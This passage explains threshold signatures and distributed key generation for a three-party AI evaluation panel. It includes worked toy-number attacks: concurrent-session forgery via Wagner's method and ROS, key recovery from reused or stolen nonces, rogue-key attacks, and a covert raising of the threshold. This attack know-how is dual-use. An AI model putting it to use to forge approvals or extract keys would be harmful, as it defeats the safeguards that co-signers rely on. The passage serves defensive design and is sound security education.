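Both signature shares happen to come to 9. Their sum is 18, which is 7 modulo 11, so z = 7.

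The combined nonces 10 and 7 add up to 17, so the group nonce is 6 modulo 11, and R = 2^6 = 18. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 6 would have computed 6 + 8·7 = 62, which is also 7 modulo 11.

The reader sees only R = 18, z = 7 and the public key 13. Modulo 23, the left side of the check is 2^7 = 13, and the right side is 18·13^8 = 18·2 = 36 = 13. The two sides match, so the signature is valid.

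### Why the binding factor exists

A simpler scheme with one nonce per party also produces valid signatures, but a dishonest party can forge them if it can keep several signing sessions open at the same time. In this scheme, each party sends R_i = g^(r_i), everyone multiplies these to get R, and each party answers with r_i + c·L_i·s_i.

Suppose the evaluator wants the developer's approval for a false result. For the pair of developer and evaluator, the Lagrange coefficients are 2 and 10, and the evaluator's signing share is 2. The attack goes as follows:

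1. The evaluator opens two sessions, each for a true result that the developer is happy to approve. The developer picks the nonces 4 and 6 and sends 2^4 = 16 and 2^6 = 18.
2. The evaluator multiplies them: 16·18 = 288, which is 12 modulo 23. It takes 12 as the R of a signature on the false result and computes the challenge that goes with it, say 9.
3. In both open sessions the evaluator still has to send its own commitment, which affects that session's challenge. It tries different commitments until the two challenges add up to 9, for example 3 and 6.
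4. The developer answers honestly. Its answers are 4 + 3·2·10 = 64, or 9, and 6 + 6·2·10 = 126, or 5.
5. The evaluator adds the two answers and gets 14, or 3. It then adds its own part for the false result, 9·10·2 = 180, or 4. The total is 7.

The pair (12, 7) is a valid signature on the false result, since 2^7 and 12·13^9 are both 13 modulo 23. The developer never saw that result, but its two honest answers added up to (4 + 6) + (3 + 6)·2·10, which is the answer it would have given to challenge 9 with nonce 10.

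With only 11 possible challenges, the third step takes a few tries. In a real group, finding challenges with the right sum is hopeless with one or two sessions but gets easier as the number of sessions grows. The computer scientist David Wagner published a method for finding them in 2002. The attacker makes a long list of possible challenges for each session, then merges the lists in pairs and keeps only the sums that match the target in some of their digits. More sessions give the attacker more lists, so each list can be shorter.

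In *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues (2019) used Wagner's method to attack all four pairing-free families of two-round multi-signatures then known. For 256-bit groups, they estimated that the attack takes 2^62 steps with 15 parallel sessions and 2^45 with 127. In *MuSig2*, Nick, Ruffing and Seurin estimate about 2^39 steps for 128 sessions, which they consider practical on off-the-shelf hardware. Three of the four families had published security proofs, each with a subtle mistake. Nick and his co-authors note that other cryptographers had described the underlying problem 15 years before one of those proofs appeared.

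The attack became much cheaper in 2021 with Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues' *On the (in)security of ROS*. ROS is the name of the mathematical problem that the attacker has to solve, and their solution needs almost no searching. In session number i, counting from 0, the attacker prepares two alternative commitments of its own, which lead to two different challenges, c_i and c′_i. It gives the session the weight

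w_i = 2^i / (c′_i − c_i).

Switching from the first alternative to the second then raises the weighted sum of the challenges by exactly 2^i. The attacker combines the honest party's commitments using the same weights to build its forged R, then computes the challenge that the weighted sum must equal. From this challenge it subtracts the weighted sum that the first alternatives would give, and it writes the difference in binary. Each binary digit determines which alternative the attacker sends in one session.

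With 256 open sessions, this attack forges a signature within seconds on an ordinary computer. Benhamouda and colleagues ran it on blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme in which the signer cannot see what it is signing, and showed how to adapt it to threshold signatures. With 128 sessions, a combination of their method and Wagner's takes about 2^32 steps. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) have since reduced the number of sessions needed for an attack that takes seconds to 192, again on blind signatures.

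A panel that signs one report at a time would never have that many sessions open. But it could plausibly have hundreds open if it signed every benchmark score separately and used software to approve routine scores automatically. The developer would have no reason to be suspicious, because every statement it approved could be true.

One remedy adds a first round in which each party sends a hash of its commitment before anyone reveals a commitment, so nobody can choose theirs in response to somebody else's. FROST and MuSig2 avoid the extra round by using the second nonce and the binding factor. The binding factor is a hash of the whole list of commitments, so when the evaluator tries a different commitment, b_1 changes, and so does the developer's combined nonce d_1 + b_1·v_1. In the toy attack, the evaluator fixed the target R = 12 before searching for suitable commitments, but under FROST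 each new commitment it tried would also change the target.

Multiplying a single nonce by a binding factor would not stop the attack, as Nick and colleagues show for MuSig2. The developer's answer would be b·r + c·L·s, which the evaluator could divide by b to get r + (c/b)·L·s. The evaluator would then run the same attack by looking for values of c/b with the right sum. When the combined nonce is d + b·v, the evaluator cannot remove b from both parts by division.

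FROST's first draft, from January 2020, was open to the same kind of attack. Komlo and Goldberg changed the signing procedure to its present form on 19 July 2020.

In FROST, the binding factors also depend on the release statement, so any edit to the statement changes all of them. This is why the parties can safely exchange commitments before they have a statement. Doing the same in the original three-round version of MuSig is dangerous. Nick's *Insecure Shortcuts in MuSig* describes an attacker who already knows the combined nonce of each session and tries different messages until the challenges add up to the value needed for a forgery. The attack takes about 2^87 operations with four sessions and about 2^32 with 32,000. In a release statement, the attacker could vary the spacing or the wording of a footnote, for example.

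### What happens when a party reuses its nonces

Each party has to use its pair of nonces once and then delete it. Write x for L_i·s_i, the signing share multiplied by its Lagrange coefficient. A signature share is then

z = d + b·v + c·x,

where anyone who followed the session knows z, b and c. The unknowns are d, v and x. If a party uses the same nonces in three sessions with the same quorum, an onlooker has three equations in three unknowns and can solve them:

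x = [(z₃ − z₁)(b₂ − b₁) − (z₂ − z₁)(b₃ − b₁)] / [(c₃ − c₁)(b₂ − b₁) − (c₂ − c₁)(b₃ − b₁)].

The pseudonymous programmer conduition (2023) derived the equivalent formula for MuSig2 in *how many nonce reuse before exposing your musig2 private key* and confirmed it with a test program.

Let the developer reuse its nonces 4 and 2 from the worked example in two more sessions with the institute:

| Session | Binding factor b | Challenge c | Signature share z |
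|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v + x = 6 modulo 11. Subtracting the first from the third gives 2v + 5x = 2. Subtracting twice v + x = 6 from 2v + 5x = 2 leaves 3x = −10, which is 1 modulo 11, so x = 4. The developer's Lagrange coefficient is 7, so its signing share is 4/7, which is 10 modulo 11. If the onlooker is the evaluator, it can combine this share with its own to compute the whole secret key.

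*A Practical Attack Against Limited MuSig2 Nonce Reuse* describes a way to exploit even one nonce reuse in MuSig2, although a single reuse gives only two equations, too few to find the signer's secret key by algebra alone. Reusing nonces to sign the same statement again is no safer, because the other party's fresh nonces change the binding factor and the challenge.

A faulty random number generator can cause nonce reuse. RFC 9591 guards against this by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with the signing share to make each nonce. If the bytes are truly random, the chance that a party repeats a nonce is at most 1 in 2^128, even over 2^64 signatures. The hash does not protect against the other likely cause, a computer returning to an earlier state. If a signing server crashes after sending its signature share and then restarts from a backup, the old nonces may still be there, apparently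 unused. A party can avoid this by keeping nonces only in working memory and starting a new session after any restart. Exchanging commitments weeks in advance increases the risk because the parties have to store their nonces until they sign.

### Why the nonces must be random

Ordinary Ed25519, a very common type of Schnorr signature, does not need random nonces. The signer derives each nonce by hashing its secret key together with the message, so a different message gives a different nonce, and signing the same message again gives the same signature. *Dangers Of Determinism In Threshold Signatures* warns that deriving nonces this way in joint signing can reveal the key.

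The evaluator only has to ask the developer to sign the same statement twice, perhaps with the excuse that the connection failed. The developer computes the same nonce both times. The evaluator sends a different commitment the second time, which changes R and so changes the challenge from c to c′. In a scheme with one nonce per party, subtracting the developer's two answers gives

z − z′ = (c − c′)·L·s_1,

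and the evaluator can solve this for the signing share s_1. With FROST's two nonces it would need a third request.

The developer cannot fix this by including the evaluator's commitment in its hash, because it has to send its own commitment before it sees the evaluator's. Instead, each party could prove that it derived its nonce by the agreed rule, which would prevent the evaluator from varying its nonce. *MuSig-DN* (2020) does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the secret key. Making the proof takes about a second, and the software is considerably more complex. *Arctic*, by Komlo and Goldberg, offers a lighter method for threshold signatures, in which signers do not have to keep secret nonces between rounds. RFC 9591 includes neither approach and requires random nonces.

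### Finding out who sent a bad signature share

Every member of the quorum has to send a correct signature share, or the signature will be invalid. Suppose that in the worked example the institute sends 4 instead of 9. The shares then sum to 13, or 2 modulo 11, and the ordinary check fails because 2^2 is 4 but 18·13^2 is 6.

The coordinator can now test each signature share separately. It has the party's commitments and its public share, so it can check that

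g^(z_i) = D_i · V_i^(b_i) · Y_i^(c·L_i).

All values below are modulo 23, except exponents, which are modulo 11. For the developer, the left side is 2^9 = 6. On the right, the commitments give 16·4^3 = 12. The public share is 2^10 = 12, and its exponent is 8·7 = 56 = 1, so it contributes 12. The right side is 12·12 = 144 = 6, which matches the left, so the developer's signature share is good. For the institute, the left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, the commitments give 13 and the public share contributes 9^7 = 4, for a product of 13·4 = 52 = 6. The two sides differ, so the institute's signature share is the bad one.

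A coordinator would normally check the finished signature first and test the individual parts only if it fails, since this takes less work when everyone has followed the protocol. The test also requires an authenticated channel, so that the coordinator knows who sent each part. Otherwise the institute could claim that someone else sent the 4 in its name.

The coordinator could make an honest party look guilty. If it sent the developer one list of commitments and later ran the test with another, the developer's correct answer would fail. An evaluation agreement could deal with this by requiring all parties, including the coordinator, to sign their messages and keep copies. Anyone could then repeat the test on the list the developer received.

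The test cannot identify a party that sends nothing. RFC 9591 leaves it to the surrounding software to detect missing messages and to the parties to decide how to handle misbehaviour. It suggests excluding the offender from future sessions. Under a 2-of-3 rule, both remaining parties would then have to sign every time, so either could block a result.

### What RFC 9591 leaves out

The specification's main text covers signing but not how the parties get their signing shares. An appendix describes one option, a trusted dealer who creates the whole key, hands out the shares and then has to delete everything. The two sides of an evaluation agreement might struggle to find a dealer they both trust that much, but other methods don't need one.

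FROST also does not guarantee that a session will finish. If the institute drops out after round one, the developer cannot carry on with the evaluator, because the binding factors and Lagrange coefficients depend on the original quorum. The coordinator must restart with a new quorum and new nonces. Additional protocols can organise these retries.

FROST also does not control what the parties sign. The coordinator supplies the message in round two, and a program that signs whatever it receives will produce valid approvals of messages nobody has read. The specification recommends that each party check the message but leaves the checks to the application.

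### Threshold BLS

BLS signatures have a threshold version too, which the cryptographer Alexandra Boldyreva described in 2003. It takes one message per party and no nonces. Party i hashes the release statement to a group element M, as in ordinary BLS, and sends

S_i = M^(s_i).

The coordinator raises each part to that party's Lagrange coefficient, L_i, and multiplies the results. The exponents L_i·s_i add up to s, so the product is M^s, the same signature the whole key would produce. Readers check it with the usual two pairings.

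In the toy group, let M = 8 again, with powers and products taken modulo 23. The developer sends 8^10 = 3, and the institute sends 8^5 = 16. The coordinator computes 3^7 = 2 and 16^5 = 6, then multiplies them to get 12, the same signature that the undivided key 7 gave in the earlier BLS example. If the evaluator takes the institute's place, the coordinator receives 3 and 18, computes 3^2 = 9 and 18^10 = 9, and multiplies them to get 81, which is again 12 modulo 23.

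The coordinator can use pairings to check each part against the sender's public share, so it can trace a bad part to its sender, as in FROST. The attacks that use many open sessions do not apply, because they depend on the attacker influencing a shared nonce.

A party can also sign without knowing who else will sign, since the coordinator applies the Lagrange coefficients afterwards. The developer could send its part and leave open whether the evaluator or the institute will complete the signature. But the developer cannot take its part back, and anyone who has kept it can finish the signature months later with one more part from either of the others. A FROST signature share, by contrast, works only for the session and quorum it was made for, so it cannot lead to an approval if the other party never answers.

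### Rounds, stored secrets and ordinary checks

| | FROST with Ed25519 | Threshold BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from each party | Two: commitments, then a signature share | One |
| Secrets kept between rounds | Two nonces, for one use only | None |
| Quorum fixed before signing | Yes | No |
| Signature plus group public key | 96 bytes | 144 bytes |
| Passes an ordinary Ed25519 check | Yes | No |

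Both methods also require each party to keep its signing share for as long as the group uses the key.

Threshold BLS is easier for signers than FROST, which takes two rounds. This matters if each organisation has to meet to approve a result and their decisions come days apart. But the two rounds need not be much of a burden, because the parties can do the first in advance or have their software do both within seconds once everyone has agreed.

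FROST signatures can be easier for readers to check. RFC 9591 defines five combinations of group and hash function, and one of them produces signatures that standard Ed25519 software accepts. For compatibility, that combination computes the challenge exactly as Ed25519 does, without the label that the specification normally adds to the hash. RFC 9591 recommends a different combination, ristretto255, so parties who want Ed25519 compatibility have to choose the Ed25519 combination deliberately. A journalist could then check the developer's and evaluator's joint approval with a tool written before FROST existed.

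The same compatibility means that the signature does not show that a 2-of-3 rule was used. One person holding the whole key could have made a signature that passes the same check. To confirm that two organisations had to agree, readers need evidence about how the parties created the key.

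## How is a shared key created without anyone holding all of it?

The simplest way to create a shared key is to have a trusted dealer generate the whole key, as in the appendix to the IRTF's FROST specification. The dealer hands out the signing shares and publishes commitments, which let the parties check that their shares belong to the same key. It should then delete the secret key s and its copies of the shares.

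Nobody can check whether the dealer kept a copy of s, and a dealer who did can sign alone for as long as the group uses the key. *The Key to FROST*, by Nick, Bickers and Ruffing, describes the dealer as a single point of failure because a hacked dealer does as much damage as a dishonest one.

Rivals have little reason to accept this. A developer that dealt the key shares could approve its own scores, and an institute that dealt them could cast all three votes when the others had trusted it with only one. Even an honest dealer weakens the signature as evidence, because a developer embarrassed by a co-signed score could claim that the dealer forged its approval. A dealer makes sense when one organisation splits its own key among its staff, since that organisation could sign alone anyway.

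### Three dealers at once

With distributed key generation (DKG), every party acts as a dealer for a secret of its own. The group's secret key is the sum of these secrets, and nobody ever computes it. Torben Pedersen published the standard version in 1991. Komlo and Goldberg's design for FROST adds a proof of possession from each party, and cryptographers call the combination PedPoP. Under the 2-of-3 rule it goes as follows:

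1. Each party picks a random line, a + bx, whose constant a is its own secret.
2. Each party publishes two commitments, g^a and g^b, and a Schnorr signature that proves it knows a.
3. Each party works out the value of its line at every party's number. It sends the other two their values in private and keeps its own.
4. Each party checks the proofs, the number of commitments and the private values it has received.
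5. Each party adds its three values to get its signing share. It multiplies everyone's first commitments to get the group public key, and deletes its line and the separate values.

Here is a run in the toy group:

| Dealer | Line | Commitments | Value for developer | Value for evaluator | Value for institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 + 2x | 8 and 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Evaluator | 6 + 7x | 18 and 13 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
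| Institute | 9 + 5x | 6 and 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Combined | 7 + 3x | 13 and 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The bottom row has the same line, shares and group public key as the earlier examples, but this time nobody has seen the 7. The method works because the sum of three lines is another line, and each party's total is a point on it.

Everyone can also use the combined commitments to compute the public shares that FROST needs to trace bad signature shares. For example, the evaluator's public share is 13·8^2 = 4, which is 2 raised to its signing share.

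For a t-of-n rule, each party chooses a polynomial with t coefficients and publishes t commitments. Each party also sends one private value to every other party, for a total of six values with three parties and 90 with ten.

### What the checks prevent

When party j receives a private value v from a dealer with commitments A and B, it checks that

g^v = A · B^j.

The evaluator, party 2, received 7 from the developer. It computes 2^7 = 13 and compares this with 8·4^2 = 128, which is also 13. If the institute had sent it 9 instead of 8, the evaluator would have computed 2^9 = 6 and 6·9^2 = 3, which don't match. Without this check, the evaluator would have computed its share as 3 instead of 2. Every signature it took part in would have failed, and the test for bad signature shares would have flagged the evaluator rather than the institute.

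A failed check does not show whether the sender or the recipient is lying, because only they have seen the value. Baird's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* describes an older procedure in which the recipient complains publicly and the sender must publish the disputed value. If that value is wrong, the group expels the sender. PedPoP instead stops when a check fails, which is tolerable for three organisations that can call one another and start again.

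The private values must be sent over a channel that hides them and shows who sent them. Anyone who intercepts the 7 and the 9 that the developer sends has two points on the developer's line and can work out its secret, 3. With all six messages, an eavesdropper could compute the whole key. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of trustees, the people who hold key shares in electronic elections, points out that the research literature assumes such channels exist. Real trustees rarely have the certified keys needed to set them up, and a single authority that certified everyone's keys could undermine the purpose of sharing. Three organisations can avoid relying on such an authority by exchanging public keys in person or on a video call.

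The proof of possession prevents a rogue-key attack. Suppose that only the developer and the evaluator take part, that both must sign, and that nobody asks for proofs. The developer publishes 8 and 4 as before. The evaluator waits to see them and then cheats:

1. It chooses 5 as the group's secret key, so the group public key has to be 2^5 = 9.
2. It publishes 9/8 as its first commitment. Dividing by 8 means multiplying by 3, so this is 27, or 4.
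3. It decides to send the developer the value 6. To make that value pass, it publishes 2^6 divided by 4 as its second commitment, which is 18/4, or 16.

The developer checks 2^6 = 18 against 4·16 = 64, which is also 18, and accepts. The group public key is 8·4 = 32, or 9, and the evaluator knows the matching secret key, so it can produce joint approvals alone. A proof of possession would have required the evaluator to know the exponent behind its first commitment, which is 5 minus the developer's secret. The proof should also cover the party's number and a session label, so that nobody can reuse someone else's proof.

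The private values alone can't stop this attack when fewer than t parties are honest. Under a 2-of-3 rule with one cheater, the two honest parties receive two points on the cheater's line, so a cheater whose values pass must know its own secret. Under 3-of-3, each party deals a curve with three coefficients, and two points don't determine the constant term. Benaloh and colleagues work through a 3-of-3 case with one honest trustee and two dishonest ones, but a single cheater would be enough. Under a 7-of-10 rule, four colluders leave only six honest parties, so they could take a key that should require seven.

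Pedersen proposed his method for groups with an honest majority. According to Benaloh and colleagues, a 2013 paper offered a security proof for every threshold but overlooked this attack. The Belenios voting system's specification cites that proof, but the attack does not work on Belenios because its software also requires each trustee to prove that it knows its final share. Benaloh and colleagues prove that the method is secure with this added requirement.

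### The attack on drand's key generation

Baird, of the security firm Sigma Prime, writes that the attack first came to light in drand, a working network whose members jointly produce public random numbers. Drand needed a threshold of more than half its members so that two separate groups could never produce competing outputs. That threshold required polynomials of a higher degree than the key generation protocol allowed.

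In Baird's version, the attackers build their polynomial from two parts. The first contains the sum of the honest parties' secrets, which the attackers don't know, multiplied by a factor that is zero at every honest party's number. The second is a random polynomial. The attackers can therefore compute the values they send to honest parties, while the first part cancels the honest secrets at x = 0. Each honest party uses up one coefficient, so the attack needs a polynomial of high degree or many accomplices, who report that their own values were fine.

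This construction needs one more colluder than the general count, which means five under a 7-of-10 rule. It also works against a more elaborate protocol by Rosario Gennaro and colleagues, in which the parties first publish commitments masked by a second polynomial.

Baird reports that drand chose a lower threshold, closer to half. He also suggests an extra first round in which each party publishes a hash of its commitments before anyone reveals theirs. The evaluator in the two-party example would then have to choose its commitments before seeing the developer's. PedPoP's proofs give the same protection without another round. An evaluation panel has good reason to insist on either the hash round or the proofs, because the rules that need this protection are those that give the developer a veto, such as 2-of-2 and 3-of-3.

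### Raising the threshold unnoticed

The second, simpler flaw is that a party can deal a polynomial with more coefficients than the rule allows and publish extra commitments to match. If the other parties' software uses all the commitments it receives without checking how many there are, all the private values pass verification.

If the developer deals 3 + 2x + 4x^2 in the toy run and publishes a third commitment, 2^4 = 16, the combined polynomial becomes 7 + 3x + 4x^2 and the signing shares become 3, 7 and 8. If the evaluator and the institute try to sign without the developer, their shares combine to 3·7 + 9·8 = 93, which is 5 modulo 11 instead of 7, so the signature is invalid. With all three parties, the coefficients are 3, 8 and 1, and the shares combine to 3·3 + 8·7 + 1·8 = 73, which is 7 modulo 11. The developer has turned a 2-of-3 rule into a 3-of-3 rule and given itself a veto. The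 others might discover this only when the developer first refuses to sign.

The developer could add another coefficient to raise the threshold to four when only three shares exist, and the group could never sign anything. *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in February 2024, focuses on this kind of sabotage. Some software could also blame honest parties for the failed signatures. The worst case is when a group moves an existing key to new shares, because a raised threshold could then destroy a key that already controls large sums of money. The company did not find the flaw in any software for moving keys.

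Trail of Bits found ten vulnerable implementations of key generation. Seven were for FROST or schemes based on it: Komlo's reference implementation, the Zcash Foundation's, Penumbra's, Frost-Dalek, Toposware's ICE-FROST, Trust Machines' WSTS and FROST-BIP340. The other three, from ZenGo-X, Safeheron and LatticeX, generate keys for threshold versions of ECDSA. By the time Trail of Bits published, Komlo, the Zcash Foundation, Safeheron and the maintainer of FROST-BIP340 had fixed the flaw or said they would.

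The fix is to count each party's commitments and stop if any party has not sent exactly t. Trail of Bits found the issue while reviewing Chainflip's software, which already made this check. The software also multiplied together the last commitment from each party and checked that the product was not 1, because a product of 1 would mean that the highest coefficients had cancelled out and fewer than t parties could sign.

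Before using the key, a panel can guard against any flaw of this kind by having every possible quorum sign a harmless test statement. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each of the three pairs would sign one, since a single test with all three parties would miss the developer's trick.

### Agreeing that the run succeeded

Suppose the institute sends a bad value to the developer and a good one to the evaluator. The developer's check fails, so the developer gives up and deletes its data. The evaluator has seen nothing wrong and publishes the group public key. The panel now advertises a 2-of-3 rule, but only two parties hold shares, and each can block the other. A dishonest party could also send different commitments to different parties, who would then compute different group public keys.

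All parties must therefore agree on what everyone published and whether the run succeeded. Nick and colleagues consider reaching this agreement the main difficulty of distributed key generation. They name three FROST implementations that leave it to the programmers using them, who must choose among many agreement protocols with subtly different guarantees.

Benaloh and colleagues report that the instructions for Verificatum, an election system, suggest that operators bring their laptops to a physical meeting and compare hashes. In ElectionGuard, another election system, each trustee hashes the public record of the key-generation run and compares the result with a hash of its own record.

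*ChillDKG*, by Ruffing and Nick, proposes a key generation protocol for Bitcoin users of FROST. The protocol builds the agreement into a variant of PedPoP. Each party starts with a long-term key pair and a list of the others' public keys. The parties encrypt their private values to those keys and send everything through a coordinator. At the end, each party signs a record of the whole run, which counts as successful only when every party has signed. A dishonest coordinator can make the run fail, but it cannot make honest parties accept different keys.

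One party may still receive the full set of signatures before another does. If the coordinator withholds them from the developer, the developer can't tell whether the run succeeded. The developer must keep its data, because the evaluator may later show it the complete set, and the developer can then use its share like any other party.

The same record serves as a backup. It contains the private values in encrypted form, and a party can recompute its signing share from the record and the secret seed behind its long-term key. The seed is the only thing each party has to keep secret. Someone who steals the record learns no signing share, and a party that loses its copy can ask any honest member for another.

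ChillDKG still appears to be unfinished. When Ruffing (2024) announced it in *BIP Draft* on 8 July 2024, it had a reference program but no fixed message format or test examples, and it could not yet identify the party that caused a failure. In January 2026, siv2r (2026) submitted a companion proposal for FROST signing on Bitcoin that leaves key generation to ChillDKG or a trusted dealer. ChillDKG is designed for Bitcoin's elliptic curve, so a panel that wants Ed25519 signatures would need an adapted version.

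Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) presented an alternative protocol that separates the dealers, who contribute the randomness, from the recipients, who end up with the shares. It supports high thresholds, and a panel could use it to let outside organisations help create the key without ever holding a share.

### Silent setup

Some newer schemes need no joint run to create the key. In hinTS, which Sanjam Garg and colleagues introduced in 2023, each party chooses a BLS key by itself and publishes the public key with some helper data, called a hint. Anyone can use these to compute one short key for the group. To sign, the parties make separate BLS signatures, and the coordinator merges them and adds a proof that enough members took part.

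The hints depend on public parameters that someone has to generate securely, though many groups can use the same ones. Readers also need special software to check the signatures. For three organisations, silent setup offers only a small gain over a merged BLS signature and a bitmap. It is more useful to groups of hundreds or thousands, where a joint run would be slow and somebody would probably be offline.

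### The DNS root key ceremonies

A reader who was not present when the parties created their key has to rely on evidence of how they did it. A key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed event for creating or registering keys, provides some of that evidence. The best-documented ceremonies are for the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Signatures that trace back to this key protect the directory from tampering. IANA, which manages the top level of the directory, holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Virginia and California.

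A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys, creates the root key whole, so it acts as the dealer. The ceremony divides access to the device, not the key itself. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device. These officers come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with the bodies that run the root. Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover that key. The policy also sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344, so protection depends on controlling who can reach the cards.

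IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes these controls. Each officer's card is in a safe deposit box that opens only with both the officer's key and the ceremony administrator's key. The boxes are in one safe and the hardware modules in another, and nobody may know the combinations to both. Staff witnesses and outside witnesses attest that everyone followed the script. To generate a key, the participants activate the first module, create the key, announce its fingerprint to the witnesses, export the public part and make encrypted backups for each site. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the script also carries timestamps and witnesses' initials. According to slides by the crypto officer Ondřej Filip, a ceremony in April 2023 that included generating a root key took 19 people three and a half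 hours, with a 44-page script.

The latest ceremony took place in Virginia on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and the logs of the computer and the hardware module. Years from now, a reader could still compare the footage with the script and check the operating system against its hash. For a ceremony that creates a key, they could also compare the announced fingerprint with the published key. But they could not look inside the module, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer and the laboratories that certify such devices for assurance that it chose the key at random and kept no hidden copy. Outside auditors review the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reports that the root key has passed 16 consecutive audits without exceptions.

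Changing a key that many people rely on takes far longer than creating it. IANA generated the present DNS root key in April 2024. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the plan was to publish the key nearly two years before using it, so that software around the world had time to add it. The new key came into use on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old one. An evaluation panel has far fewer people to reach, but it should also publish a new key some time before using it.

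### How drand's members create a key

The drand network is closer to what an evaluation panel would need, because its members create a key that none of them holds in full. They make up the League of Entropy, which drand's website describes as a coalition of 15 independent organisations. Its newer service, quicknet, started on 23 August 2023 and publishes a random number every three seconds (drand, 2023). Each number comes from a threshold BLS signature.

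QRL's *Celebrating Six Years of Post-Quantum Security* describes how a group to which QRL belongs creates a shared key. Each member first generates a long-term key pair for its server. The organisers distribute a group file containing the public keys, and the servers then run the key generation protocol. According to *Setup Phase*, documentation that Cloudflare, another member, updated in August 2026, each server receives the group public key and its own share of the private key, and no server knows the whole private key.

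The hash of the group file covers the members' public keys and positions, the threshold, the start time and, once it exists, the group public key. Members can compare this hash to confirm that they agree on all of these. The thresholds are just over half the number of members. An earlier drand service, since retired, ran on 21 servers with a threshold of 11, according to the League of Entropy's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. Members also hold later ceremonies to issue new shares. Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a project tracker's page, lists these throughout 2026.

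### Who supplies the software?

Dividing a key among several people achieves little if one organisation controls all their equipment. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, where ordinary citizens acted as trustees under a threshold scheme, using devices supplied by the organisers with the software already installed. The devices needed the trustees' fingerprints, but the election administrator afterwards kept them in its own safes together with thumb drives holding copies of the keys, in case a device failed.

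Organisers have an understandable motive for keeping copies of the shares, since people will blame them if a volunteer loses one and nobody can count the votes. A company that runs an evaluation programme could face the same pressure, so the agreement should forbid central copies and provide another way to recover from a loss.

Ideally, the developer, the evaluator and the institute would each bring its own computer and get the software independently. Using two or three different programs would be better, since a hidden flaw in one would expose only some of the shares. The organisations could meet on a recorded video call, run PedPoP, read out the hash of the public record and make the test signatures. Each would then sign the record and publish it on its own website.

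A later reader could check every proof of possession in that record, count the commitments and recompute the group public key. This would show that the published run created a key requiring two shares. The three signatures on the record would show that each organisation vouched for the run. The reader would still have to trust that the organisations used sound software and did not pool their shares afterwards.

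### Registering keys instead

Most of this work is unnecessary if the parties sign with their own keys. Each organisation creates its key whenever it likes and submits the public key, with a proof of possession if the panel merges BLS signatures. The parties send no private values, so they need no encrypted channels, and there is no polynomial that could be used to raise the threshold. They do not have to be online together, and if one party makes a mistake, only that party has to start again.

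Someone could still swap a key on the published list, so each party has to check that its own key is correct and that everyone has the same list. The panel could do this on a short call, where each party reads out the fingerprint of its key and then signs the full list and the threshold.

The software is simpler too when each trustee makes its own key. Benaloh and colleagues note that a dozen lines of Python are enough, so a knowledgeable trustee can read the program during the ceremony. At a university election at UCLouvain in Belgium, the trustees used laptops without hard disks or network hardware, started from CDs that the organisers destroyed afterwards. Outside experts supervised the small program. The trustees then compared the public keys on the election website with their own copies. Few people could review a full threshold protocol on the spot, so a panel that wants to use such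 a protocol would have to have the program reviewed in advance and compare its hash on the day.

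## How does each party protect its signing share?

Each party must guard its signing share for as long as the group uses the key. The group can tolerate the theft of up to t − 1 shares, but an attacker who steals t shares has the key.

### What a thief can do

Under the 2-of-3 rule, someone who steals the developer's signing share (10 in the toy group) gains the developer's vote but not the key. If they can also pose as the developer in a signing session, they need only one other party to approve their statement. The developer may never notice the theft, because copying the share leaves the original in place and one share alone can't produce a signature that would raise suspicion.

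An outsider has to rob two of the three parties. A dishonest evaluator has to rob only one, because it already holds a share.

With two shares, the thief can compute the secret key, 7, and sign anything without contacting anybody. Readers can't tell these signatures from genuine ones, and the thief can put any date on a release statement. The panel would have to abandon the key, and older signatures would also be in doubt unless a public log or other evidence showed when they first appeared.

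A thief who steals a party's two FROST nonces and sees the signature share made with them can compute the party's signing share. The coordinator sees every signature share, and RFC 9591 allows the parties to send them over a public channel. In the earlier worked example, the developer's nonces were 4 and 2, its binding factor was 3 and its signature share was 9. The thief computes the combined nonce, 4 + 3·2 = 10, and subtracts it from 9, which leaves −1, or 10 modulo 11. This result is the developer's signing share multiplied by the challenge and the Lagrange coefficient. The product of those two is 8·7 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11, so the signing share is 10. The thief needs only one signing session, whereas an onlooker who exploits reused nonces needs three. Threshold BLS isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't use nonces.

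### Multichain and separate control

A threshold gives no protection if one person can reach enough shares to meet it. Multichain ran a bridge that let customers lock coins on one blockchain and receive equivalent tokens on another. It divided control of the locked coins among several servers. One customer, the Fantom Foundation, later told a court that Multichain's terms had promised servers "incapable of one-person control".

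On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The server operators then told the team that their access no longer worked. In a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the company said that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account and that no one else on the team could log in to it. The Block reported that police had also taken his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

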